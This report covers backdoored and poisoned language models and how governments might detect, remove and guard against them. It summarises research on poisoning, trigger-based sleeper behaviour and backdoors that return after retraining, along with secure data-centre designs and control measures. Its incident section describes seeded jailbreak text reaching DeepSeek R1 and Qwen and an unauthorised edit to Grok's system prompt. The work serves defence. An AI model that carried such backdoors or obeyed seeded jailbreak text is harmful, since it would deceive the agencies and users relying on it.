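A defender who can detect a backdoor from a model's internal activity may still be unable to switch it off there. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's account of its sleeper-agent probes worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a defender would rarely know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could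 miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers, so anyone checking a repaired model should read some of its prose.

Auditors do better when they can examine a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover the objectives. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools that separate a model's internal activity into distinct features could recover the objective. In their own study of narrow secret loyalties, black-box audits rarely found the loyalty, while checks of the training data did better.

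Data checks that judge examples one at a time could also underestimate what the whole dataset will teach a model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor alone but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave it unclear which feature the model should react to, and the clean ones make this clear by showing normal behaviour without the trigger.

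Customers who see only a model's answers have fewer options. Reese and colleagues describe one called Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model to set out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning matches the answer. In theory, a trigger makes the model jump straight to the attacker's output. The check costs little to run and needs no access to the weights, but it relies on the suspect model's account of its reasoning.

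### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI came to work on removal as well as detection, partly because a large model is often too expensive to discard on suspicion. If defenders could safely clean any model, they also would not need to know which ones an attacker had altered. TrojAI's last rounds, in June and October 2024, included tests of repair methods.

The programme ended without a dependable method. Reese and colleagues conclude that the available techniques can reduce the threat, but that a defender cannot be certain nothing remains. They also conclude that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Adversarial training, which corrects a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, can even backfire. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

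Newer methods for language models look better, at least in their own tests. In November 2026 Antipov reported on three ways of disabling backdoors. In some trials, they cut the attack success rate from nearly 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent. One of the three is for developers who train on data they do not fully trust. It adds several specialised blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them during training and then switches off that block.

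*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents the most ambitious of the three methods, which requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Li and Kim first showed why precise removal is hard. In a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters, the link between trigger and behaviour was spread across many layers, and it kept working unless they undid the relevant changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks.

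Their method borrows an idea from vaccination. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model and train both copies in a pair on the same clean examples, but teach one of them an additional backdoor with an invented trigger. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the other's isolates the change caused by the new backdoor. Any older backdoor largely cancels out, because both copies inherited it. Li and Kim then score each channel, a group of weights that work together, as follows:

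score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement between the changes

Agreement is the cosine similarity of the changes in two pairs, with negative values counted as zero. Channels with high scores presumably help to connect triggers in general, including the unknown one, with behaviours. Li and Kim reset the top 3 per cent of channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 per cent in a 13-billion-parameter model, then retrained each briefly on about 200 clean examples. The agreement term contributed little to removal. In one test, attack success was 10.3 per cent after ranking channels by size alone and 10.7 per cent after using both terms, though using both preserved slightly more of the model's ability.

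They tested five kinds of attack on two behaviours: slanting the sentiment of answers and refusing legitimate requests. They also tried a version that edits only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a model without changing the original ones. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model and backdoor | Before | After editing the full model | After editing only the adapter |
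|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, sentiment | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion parameters, sentiment | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, refusal | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13 billion parameters, refusal | 87.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

(The paper prints 84.75 per cent as the starting average in the last row, but its five individual results average 87.75.)

These are large reductions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data left the smaller refusal model at about 83 per cent, which is no improvement. But the larger refusal model still responded to its trigger more than a quarter of the time after full editing, much worse than the headline range in Antipov's report. Full editing also did not fully restore ability. After it was used to remove one of the sentiment attacks, the smaller model solved 17.6 per cent of a set of maths word problems, up from 13.6 per cent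 before treatment but below the 23.0 per cent solved by a model that had never been poisoned. The models in the table date from 2023 and are small by current standards, and all five attacks predate the defence, so none was designed to evade it.

Other researchers have also planted known backdoors to help remove unknown ones. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* adds known backdoors to a compromised model, which makes the old and new ones cluster together in its internal representations, and then trains the model to give harmless answers. It cut average attack success to 4.41 per cent. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor measurably weakened several others, across six models. A developer could therefore plant a controlled backdoor during pre-training and remove it later, in the hope of weakening any that an attacker had added. *Removing the NEEDLE in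 the Haystack* (2026) addresses an easier case, in which the defender already knows the trigger, but this is realistic mainly after an incident.

A backdoor may remain in a model even if attacks rarely succeed after treatment. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined this in adapters for fairly small language models. Their edit takes under five seconds to find and remove the direction in which a trigger most changes the adapter's output. It cut attack success from 60.4 per cent to zero, and it worked even when they calibrated it with polite phrases such as "thank you" instead of the real trigger. They then retrained the treated models with a single pass through five poisoned examples, and attack success rose to between 92 and 100 per cent for most of the existing editing methods they tried. One of these was Li and Kim's adapter method, another of the three in Antipov's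 report.

Retraining a clean model on the same five examples produced no working backdoor after one pass, but a fully working one after two. An attacker who can retrain an agency's model therefore gains only a small head start from what the treatment left behind, and the agency's larger problem is that the attacker can retrain it at all. The result matters more for certifying repairs, because testers could briefly retrain a copy of the treated model and see whether the backdoor returns faster than it would take hold in a clean one. Fu and Gao's improved edit passed this test after one pass of retraining. With the help of a clean reference adapter, it also held attack success to 43 per cent after two passes.

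### Screening many models

Suppose a government agency screens 1,000 models, one of which an attacker has altered, using a detector that catches 90 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. On average, the detector will flag 49.95 clean models (0.05 × 999) and 0.9 tampered ones, a total of 50.85. The chance that a flagged model is the altered one is therefore 0.9 ÷ 50.85, or just under 1.8 per cent.

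The same detector would look excellent on a research test set in which half the models had been tampered with. The next table uses the same invented error rates and changes only how many of the 1,000 models were tampered with.

| Tampered models | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged model is tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
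| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Nobody knows which row best describes the models that governments use. The lack of known attacks suggests that tampering is as rare as in the first row, or rarer. If so, a flag is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it is far from enough evidence to accuse the supplier. If each follow-up took one week, one specialist would need about a year to investigate 51 flags.

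Catching more of the tampered models would barely make flags more reliable. Even if a detector caught every one, a flagged model would have only about a 2 per cent chance of having been tampered with if the detector also flagged 5 per cent of clean models. For a flag to be more likely right than wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.09 per cent, or one clean model in 1,100. Testers would need several thousand clean models to measure a rate that low.

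A second test is more practical. With the same error rates, it would reduce the false flags to two or three and raise the chance that a remaining flag is correct to about 24 per cent. However, the two tests together would miss the tampered model 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. These figures assume that the tests' errors are unrelated, but two detectors that both react to natural shortcuts would flag the same clean models. Weight analysis followed by trigger inversion therefore seems a better combination than two versions of either. Trigger inversion, which needs more computing, would be run only on the models that weight analysis flags.

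The numbers could easily be larger. Hugging Face, a public library of models, hosts more than 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell whether that person had also added a backdoor. A detector with the invented 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 450 of these models if nearly all were clean.

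An agency could instead treat every model as suspect and clean them all. In the example, 999 sound models would go through a procedure that might make some of them worse, and the agency would have to test each one again. This could be worthwhile for a handful of models in critical roles. For everyday office work, it would be cheaper to approve a few models and inspect each thoroughly, although more offices would then depend on any tampered model that inspection missed.

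## Engineering designs for protecting models from design to deployment

Since nobody can yet reliably find or remove a backdoor in a finished model, a government's confidence in a model must depend largely on how the developer built and stored it. Security engineers have proposed protections for every stage of that work. Nearly all are designs based on experts' experience with classified buildings and conventional computer networks. Nobody appears to have published the results of a determined attack on a complete system built to the strictest of these designs.

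Developers can't simply adopt an existing security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. Many of the controls apply, but the standards suit a different kind of facility. Ordinary data centres put much of their defence at the edge, where data enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips inside the building, possibly too fast for existing tools to inspect. The standards also do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that developers save so they can resume after a failure. Checkpoints need protection because anyone who alters one before training resumes also alters the model.

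*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft written jointly with CAISI, likewise found no established standards or best practices specific to AI data centers (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft covers only the computing equipment and leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to separate work. Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to start from NIST's strictest general controls and write down where AI hardware needs something different.

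### What hashes and signatures prove

Most of the designs rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only a single bit when stored on a computer. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a different file that shares it.

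Suppose an agency approves a model and records the hash of its weights file. Before loading the model each morning, the agency's servers compute the hash again. If one weight out of a trillion has changed, the new hash will be different. But the check works only if the recorded hash can be trusted. For example, an attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it.

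A digital signature deals with that problem. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature for a different file without the private key. An attacker who steals the private key, or bribes someone allowed to use it, could therefore sign a tampered model.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the weights came to have their values. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents and then signs the result, every later check will pass, because the agency has received exactly the file that the developer made. Every office whose copy matches the hash will have the same backdoor. If the backdoor is discovered, the agency can search its servers for that hash to find every copy. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so an agency that does either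 has to record and sign its own version.

### Buildings, chips, staff and suppliers

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., version 0.1, March 2026) is the most detailed design for the years before training starts. It adds to an existing NIST catalogue of controls and includes only measures with long lead times. A developer that followed all of it would still need most of the ordinary controls found on high-security government networks.

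The building designs are based on the US rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. Anyone with network access to a protected model would work in a sealed zone with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers emit. The racks that hold the models would need their own shielding, strong enough to weaken those signals by a factor of ten billion.

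Much of this construction protects secrets. An eavesdropper in the car park might learn part of a model from stray signals, but could use them to alter the model only indirectly, by picking up a key. Thiergart and colleagues write that the building rules a site needs will depend on whether its owner fears only theft or also sabotage, though version 0.1 doesn't sort the rules into two lists. A government that mainly wants to protect integrity could therefore overspend on shielding if it adopted all the rules.

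Chips have more to do with integrity. An AI chip sits in a server run by an ordinary processor, called the host, and an intruder who takes over the host may be able to read or change what the chip is working on. The draft calls for chips that control which parts of their memory the host can access, accept only firmware (built-in, low-level software) signed by the manufacturer, and run only code signed by the developer. These chips can also send other machines a signed statement of their identity and firmware, a procedure called attestation.

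Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware runs beneath the operating system and an implant in it can survive a complete reinstallation of that system or a new disk. One weak point is the small controller that administrators use to restart and update each server remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat the network connecting these controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building, since an intruder there could spread through the whole cluster.

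Current chips fall short of what the draft asks for. Thiergart and colleagues say that in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a secure area in the host processor, and that commercial security designs don't account for attackers who can physically handle the hardware. They leave open whether suitable chips will be on sale in time. They want buyers to test a sample of each delivery, which would expose a security feature that fails in every chip but would probably miss a few chips that someone altered in transit. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 were altered, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. The draft also asks for physical inspection of critical components, including X-rays and electrical tests.

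Staff vetting follows a five-step scale. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two groups also have interviews and reference checks. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest group and every 13 months for the highest. Only the highest group may enter the sealed zones without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. The weakness is that the company's own security chief, or a site manager, certifies that the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It would probably give the least protection against a chief executive who can dismiss the certifier. They also haven't settled how to vet foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how much staff monitoring is feasible under privacy laws such as California's and Illinois's.

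Hardware suppliers would have to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. For encrypted links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device does not expose the traffic. This follows a US National Security Agency practice called the "Rule of Two".

Software is harder to restrict in this way. *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report, suggested that an SL5 developer should use only software written in-house or by extremely reliable providers. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that new internal tools have had far fewer users to find their faults than the popular public tools they replace. Hiring more engineers to write them also creates more potential insider threats. Replacing every outside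 tool could therefore leave a developer with more exploitable bugs for some years, even though fewer outsiders could plant one.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security into a facility from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting, and sometimes the only possibility. This is urgent because US companies are building so quickly. Their spending on physical assets rose by 40 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and they were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Any large site finished without these measures will later have to be rebuilt, replaced or used for less sensitive work.

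### Weight enclaves and the limits on data

The draft SL5 standard sets out two layers of network isolation inside the buildings. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other external system, although it may link several sites. It contains weight enclaves, which are small separate networks that hold the protected models and the machines that must read the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running the models all take place in these enclaves, along with research on the models' internal activity.

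Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and every program must pass testing and be signed before it goes in. Research would slow drastically if these rules applied to the whole company, so the outer network allows unreviewed experiments, including ones that AI models write, as long as they run in confined environments with few privileges.

Each enclave has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't chosen a figure. A model with 5 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying it out would take nearly four months, even if nobody noticed and the thief could use the whole connection. The method works only if the model is far larger than the useful output. A developer could reduce the output by removing the model's hidden reasoning before sending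 its answers out.

This limit makes it difficult to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large updates. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, and bigger transfers would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one physical delivery a day. They also ask whether any long-distance link can be made safe against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in series. If not, developers may have to choose between SL5 protection and the distributed training that some now use.

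A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect integrity. *Implications of the AI security gap* explains that little data has to leave an isolated network, while a great deal has to enter it. At roughly four bytes per token, the 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues come to about 1.7 megabytes, which would pass through the same one-megabyte-per-second connection in under two seconds. No developer could limit incoming data to that rate, because 100 trillion tokens of training data would take more than 12 years to arrive.

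The draft relies on screening instead. All outside data, including training text, images, code and test questions, first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software scans it for poisoning and other hostile content and quarantines anything suspicious, and people then review all or a sample of the quarantined material. The developer records which version of the scanner checked which data so that it can rescan old data when detection improves. But reviewers have little chance of catching a poisoned document that the software does not flag. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and list reliable detection as an open research question, so even the strictest published design cannot reliably detect poisoned data.

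The next table roughly classifies the draft's main measures by what they contribute. The classification is inferred from how each one works, since nobody has measured their effects separately.

| Measure in the SL5 draft | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms and racks | Main purpose | Little direct effect |
| Limit on outgoing data | Main purpose | Almost none |
| No external network connections | Strong | Stops remote intruders, but not poisoned data |
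| Vetting and two-person rules | Strong | Strong against a lone insider |
| Only signed code near the weights | Strong | Strong against unauthorised edits |
| Chips that verify their firmware | Useful | Strong against hidden changes to hardware software |
| Screening of incoming data | None | Main defence against poisoning, but unreliable |

Experts disagree about how much protection such a package would give in practice. The essay quotes RAND as reporting that some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states.

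### Protecting the data and the filters

Once a project is under way, many integrity measures consist of keeping good records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source address and collection time of web data, and log every filter and change applied to it. For text generated by a model, the record should name the model, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text is unrelated to the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, happens only when both models derive from the same base, so text from a developer's own models deserves particular care.

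The developer can then keep the data on write-once storage, which allows a file to be read many times but never overwritten, and hold further copies at other sites. Recomputing the hashes at intervals shows whether anyone has changed a copy. These measures protect data only from the moment of collection, so they don't help if the web page was already poisoned. After an incident, the log can still show which models used a bad source and which filter let it through. Guo and Tomlinson want such records to trace data through to its influence on the weights, but note that the logging must not slow the computation, which makes it a serious engineering problem.

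Purchased data is more vulnerable because a vendor's signature on a file doesn't show who wrote the examples or whether anyone paid them to include something else. Banerjee and Aarne want vendors to provide auditable custody records or cryptographic guarantees of where data came from, and say the methods still need research.

Developers should also keep their data filter code secret, so that attackers can't test poisoned text against it. Any change to a filter should need approval from several people and leave a tamper-proof record. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the work, with one team writing the spam filter and another looking for hidden messages, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They concede that this could make the filters worse and leave only a few powerful people with a complete view of the system.

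To check that a filter still works, a developer can plant known bad samples, called canaries, in the incoming data. If the canaries get through, someone may have tampered with the filter or replaced it. The test takes few resources, and the developer can repeat it every day. It can't detect a filter that fails only on a kind of poison the canaries don't include, and an insider who knows the canaries could build a weakened filter that still catches them.

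Two-person approval of changes to data, filters or weights should require more than a second person's click. Thiergart and colleagues want software to enforce it cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. This stops one dishonest engineer but not two who collude, and it gives little protection if the second person approves 50 requests a day without reading them.

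### Checking a model that is still changing

A model's weights keep changing during training, so there is no fixed hash to check them against. Signed checkpoints solve part of this problem. The system computes and signs a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, then checks the file against that hash before reloading it. This check is important because training runs may restart often. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failure can halt a run. Each restart from a saved file gives an attacker a chance to substitute a poisoned model, which the signature check prevents as long as the attacker cannot also sign checkpoints.

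The only thorough way to check the training between two checkpoints is to repeat it. An auditor starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the steps with the same batches of data, settings and random numbers, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The two should match exactly, but Banerjee and Aarne note that training is not deterministic in practice. Thousands of chips add up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and each order produces slightly different rounding errors. Guo and Tomlinson describe another complication, silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gets a sum wrong without reporting an error. An auditor who finds a mismatch must then decide whether rounding, a bad chip or an attack caused it. Allowing for small differences solves the rounding problem but could let an attacker hide changes within that margin.

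The records would also be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne list what an auditor might need from every training step, including the weights before and after and the data used, and expect storing it all to be impractical. A rough calculation supports this expectation. If the 5-trillion-weight model learned from 100 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million, training would take 2 million steps. Saving 10 terabytes of weights at each step would require 20 million terabytes. Saving only a 32-byte hash at each step would require 64 megabytes in total, but an auditor cannot restart training from a hash.

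A compromise is to record hashes at every step, keep full copies less often and recheck a random sample of steps. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking how data centres use their chips, relies on this kind of random sampling. The operator has to hand over its records before it learns which parts the auditor will examine, so it can't alter them afterwards. Sampling is good at catching repeated cheating. If an attacker had interfered with 1 per cent of the 2 million steps, rechecking 1,000 steps at random would almost certainly reveal it. But a model swap needs only one false step, and the same 1,000 checks would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. To catch swaps, auditors should therefore concentrate on unusual moments, such as restarts and sudden jumps in the weights.

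Even a perfect replay would prove only that the developer trained the model as recorded. If the training data was poisoned, the replay would reproduce the backdoor and the hashes would still match.

### Release and daily use

Before a model goes into service, Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve it and someone independent to confirm that the file on the servers is the approved checkpoint. A log should name the approvers and record the tests and the model's intended behaviour. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a similar human sign-off because staff may release the wrong version by accident. An agency can justify the procedure by the risk of such accidents alone, even if it doubts that anyone will attack it.

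After release, the operator should regularly compare the hash of the running model with the approved one. An intruder who controls the server could make it report the approved hash no matter which model is running, so Banerjee and Aarne prefer that the hash be reported through a hardware-protected channel. Attestation by the chip is one way to do this. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a white paper on such systems for running models confidentially. Checking only the stored file also misses changes made in memory. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on attacks that make a model much less accurate by disturbing a graphics processor's memory cells. These attacks would leave the file on disk, and therefore its hash, unchanged.

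The system prompt needs the same treatment. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could put a backdoor's trigger there, so that the model would misbehave in every conversation. A prompt is short and rarely changes, so it is easy to hash. But the documents a model searches may change every hour, so a fixed hash cannot cover them. They need controls more like those for training data, with a record of who added each document and when.

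An agency that uses a model over the internet can do little of this itself, so it has to ask the supplier for attestation, a contractual promise or an outside audit.

Restricted permissions are the main protection that still works when a model was compromised from the start. They are part of AI control, a field that assumes a model may be compromised and limits the damage it can do. An agency can give a model one narrow task, run it in an isolated environment and log its actions for review. If a coding model can propose changes but not install them, a backdoor in it can do harm only when a human reviewer carelessly approves a harmful change. The drawback is that an assistant that must ask permission for everything saves less work.

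Governments might be able to protect models in use well before they can protect training to the same level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models and are connected through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It concludes that these facilities can be built now with proven technology, although the next step it proposes is detailed design and prototyping. Because the facilities have fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside, RAND recommends them for national security and emergency work rather than general use. Fixed software makes integrity easier to check, because the approved hash remains valid until the model is updated. However, these facilities would also preserve any backdoor already in the model.

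### Buying from several developers

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and have staff use them to check each other's work. The benefit depends on how agencies use the models. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 1 per cent chance of delivering a compromised model. If an agency divides the three models among its offices, the chance that at least one office has a bad model rises to about 3 per cent, though each bad model reaches fewer people. If all three models answer every important question and the majority decides, an attacker has to compromise at least two of them, which has about a 0.03 per cent chance of happening.

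Real suppliers are not fully independent. They collect many of the same web pages and may buy from the same data vendors and chip makers, so one poisoned source could affect all three. A government would gain more from using three suppliers if their data and hardware differed.

Voting also works only when the answers are comparable, as when three models independently classify an image or check code for flaws. Three policy briefings will differ in many harmless ways, so a slight slant in one could pass for a difference in style. Running every task on three models also costs roughly three times as much, so agencies would probably reserve voting for decisions where a wrong answer could do serious damage.

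### What the protections would cost

There are almost no published cost estimates. The clearest is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's security levels, writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". He does not separate the cost of security from the cost of building a very large data centre, so the figure does not show how much SL5 adds. He also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most determined states. He proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, which would reveal design problems before the government committed the larger sum.

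The SL5 draft contains no cost estimate for defenders, and there seems to be no published price for the integrity measures alone, such as signed checkpoints, data records and protected filters. Some of these must be cheap, since a computer working at one gigabyte per second could hash the 10-terabyte model in under three hours, and several in parallel could do it in minutes. Full records of every training step would be very expensive. A government could ask for the cheap measures immediately, without waiting for a decision about special buildings.

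Lost working time may cost developers more than equipment does, but the evidence is entirely qualitative. Banerjee and Aarne write that "productivity taxes" put companies off, but do not estimate them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect major organisational trade-offs at the top levels of protection for research secrets. *Implications of the AI security gap* gives the fullest description of what researchers would face. They would wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools, lose access when a false alarm locked their workspace, and have fewer colleagues to discuss their work with. They might also be unable to use the newest models to speed up their research. These predictions are reasonable, but they come from one person, and nobody seems to have compared the output of similar teams with and without the restrictions.

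Strict security would also hinder the work of checking models for tampering. The essay predicts that it would slow safety research more than other work, because safety researchers need broad access to the most powerful models, and that it could especially affect studies of a model's internal activity. Those studies include the white-box tests that are best at finding hidden behaviour. A developer that secures its weights against theft should therefore reserve space, computing power and vetted staff inside the enclave for the people who look for tampering.

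## Incidents and tests of AI systems in use

The best-known case of someone corrupting an AI model outside the laboratory is also one of the least certain. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", a Chinese reasoning model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. If that is right, one person with no special access backdoored a widely used model, as Souly and colleagues did with much smaller models in an experiment.

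### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) make the claim in *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and had posted a collection on the code-sharing site GitHub covering more than 25 models. The prompt asked R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. R1 dropped its usual restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny report that it did so without live internet access, and they conclude that it must have learned the jailbreak from the collection during training. The timing also matched a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

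They inferred this from R1's behaviour. They give no training data, success rate or comparison with a model trained before the repository existed. At one point they say only that the models were "trained on or partially informed by" it. The prompt also begins by asking for research, and a chatbot with web search switched on might well respond by searching the web. One of the two people vouching for the attack is also credited with it.

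Live search did play a part in a very similar case. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said the jailbreak worked by having the model's search tool fetch text he had seeded online months earlier. Some observers called this training data poisoning, although Pliny didn't. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while working. He said the same text could become data poisoning if a later model were trained on it.

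R1 may have misbehaved even without planted text. CAISI later tested an updated version, R1-0528, which it considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models it examined. That version still complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, so another successful jailbreak is poor evidence of poisoning.

R1's weights are public, so anyone could test the claim properly by running the model on a computer with no network connection, giving it the prompt a few hundred times, and then repeating the test with an invented username in place of Pliny's. If the real name worked far more often, R1 probably learned something specific about Pliny in training. Until somebody publishes such a test, the case is a plausible but unconfirmed example of data poisoning.

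The two explanations call for different protections. If the text came through training, a filter for known jailbreak collections might have removed it, and source records would at least have shown where it came from. If R1 found the text by searching, no training filter would have helped, and the operator would have needed to stop the model from treating web pages as instructions. The model would have passed a hash check in either case.

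### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports. On this account, the attacker altered Grok's instructions but not its weights.

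xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). A written rule was therefore not enough. The servers could have enforced it by refusing to load any prompt that lacked valid signatures from two people. xAI promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, so by its own account this was not the first failure of its kind.

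There is good evidence that Grok's system prompt changed, but only xAI has described how, and "unauthorised" is the company's own word. xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Outsiders can now read the system prompts on GitHub, but that doesn't prove that the published version is the one running.

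Users noticed the change quickly because the subject appeared in Grok's replies on unrelated topics. An instruction that slanted only answers about one arms supplier, for example, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Files on public model-sharing sites

A model from a public library can damage an agency's network even if the model's weights are sound. Some file formats can contain commands that run as soon as a user loads the model, and many models come with their own code, which runs only if the user allows it. An attacker could use either to steal passwords. None of TrojAI's methods for finding backdoors in weights would detect this, because the malicious part is ordinary software.

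*DeepSht*, an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, found nothing overtly malicious in the code of DeepSeek's official R1 repository, but warned that this could change at any moment. Copies are harder to vouch for, because a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models. Many were legitimate variants, but an attacker could hide among them by publishing under a slightly misspelt name. The number of results doesn't show how many of the files are harmful.

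These protections cost little. An agency can download one approved version, record its hash, choose a format that stores only numbers, and load the model on an isolated machine first. The documentation for Transformers, a popular software library for loading models, advises against running bundled code from untrusted repositories. The hash must come from the real developer's page, though, not an impostor's.

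### Binance's own AI tool

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 involved one of Binance's own AI tools. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said the attackers might have got in through an engineer's compromised laptop. The company's fuller report of 3 November listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

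The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance caught this and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware, which Binance's security software missed. The attackers could now replace legitimate tools on his machine with malicious ones. On 20 October they used that machine and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers.

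Nobody has publicly explained what the attackers did with the tool. They may have altered it, fed it hostile instructions, or used it as the engineer could. Only the first two would be tampering in a strict sense, and nothing published suggests that anyone changed a model's weights. Binance calls its report preliminary and is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026). Bulusu's *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (2026) reports that the company has since hired Mandiant and two other firms to review its security.

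In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the rest of the attack needed no AI. He recommends running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. That would probably have contained the coding test before the AI tool was involved. Tight limits on what the tool could do to other people's computers might have stopped the later step, but checking the hash of the model's weights would probably not have helped.

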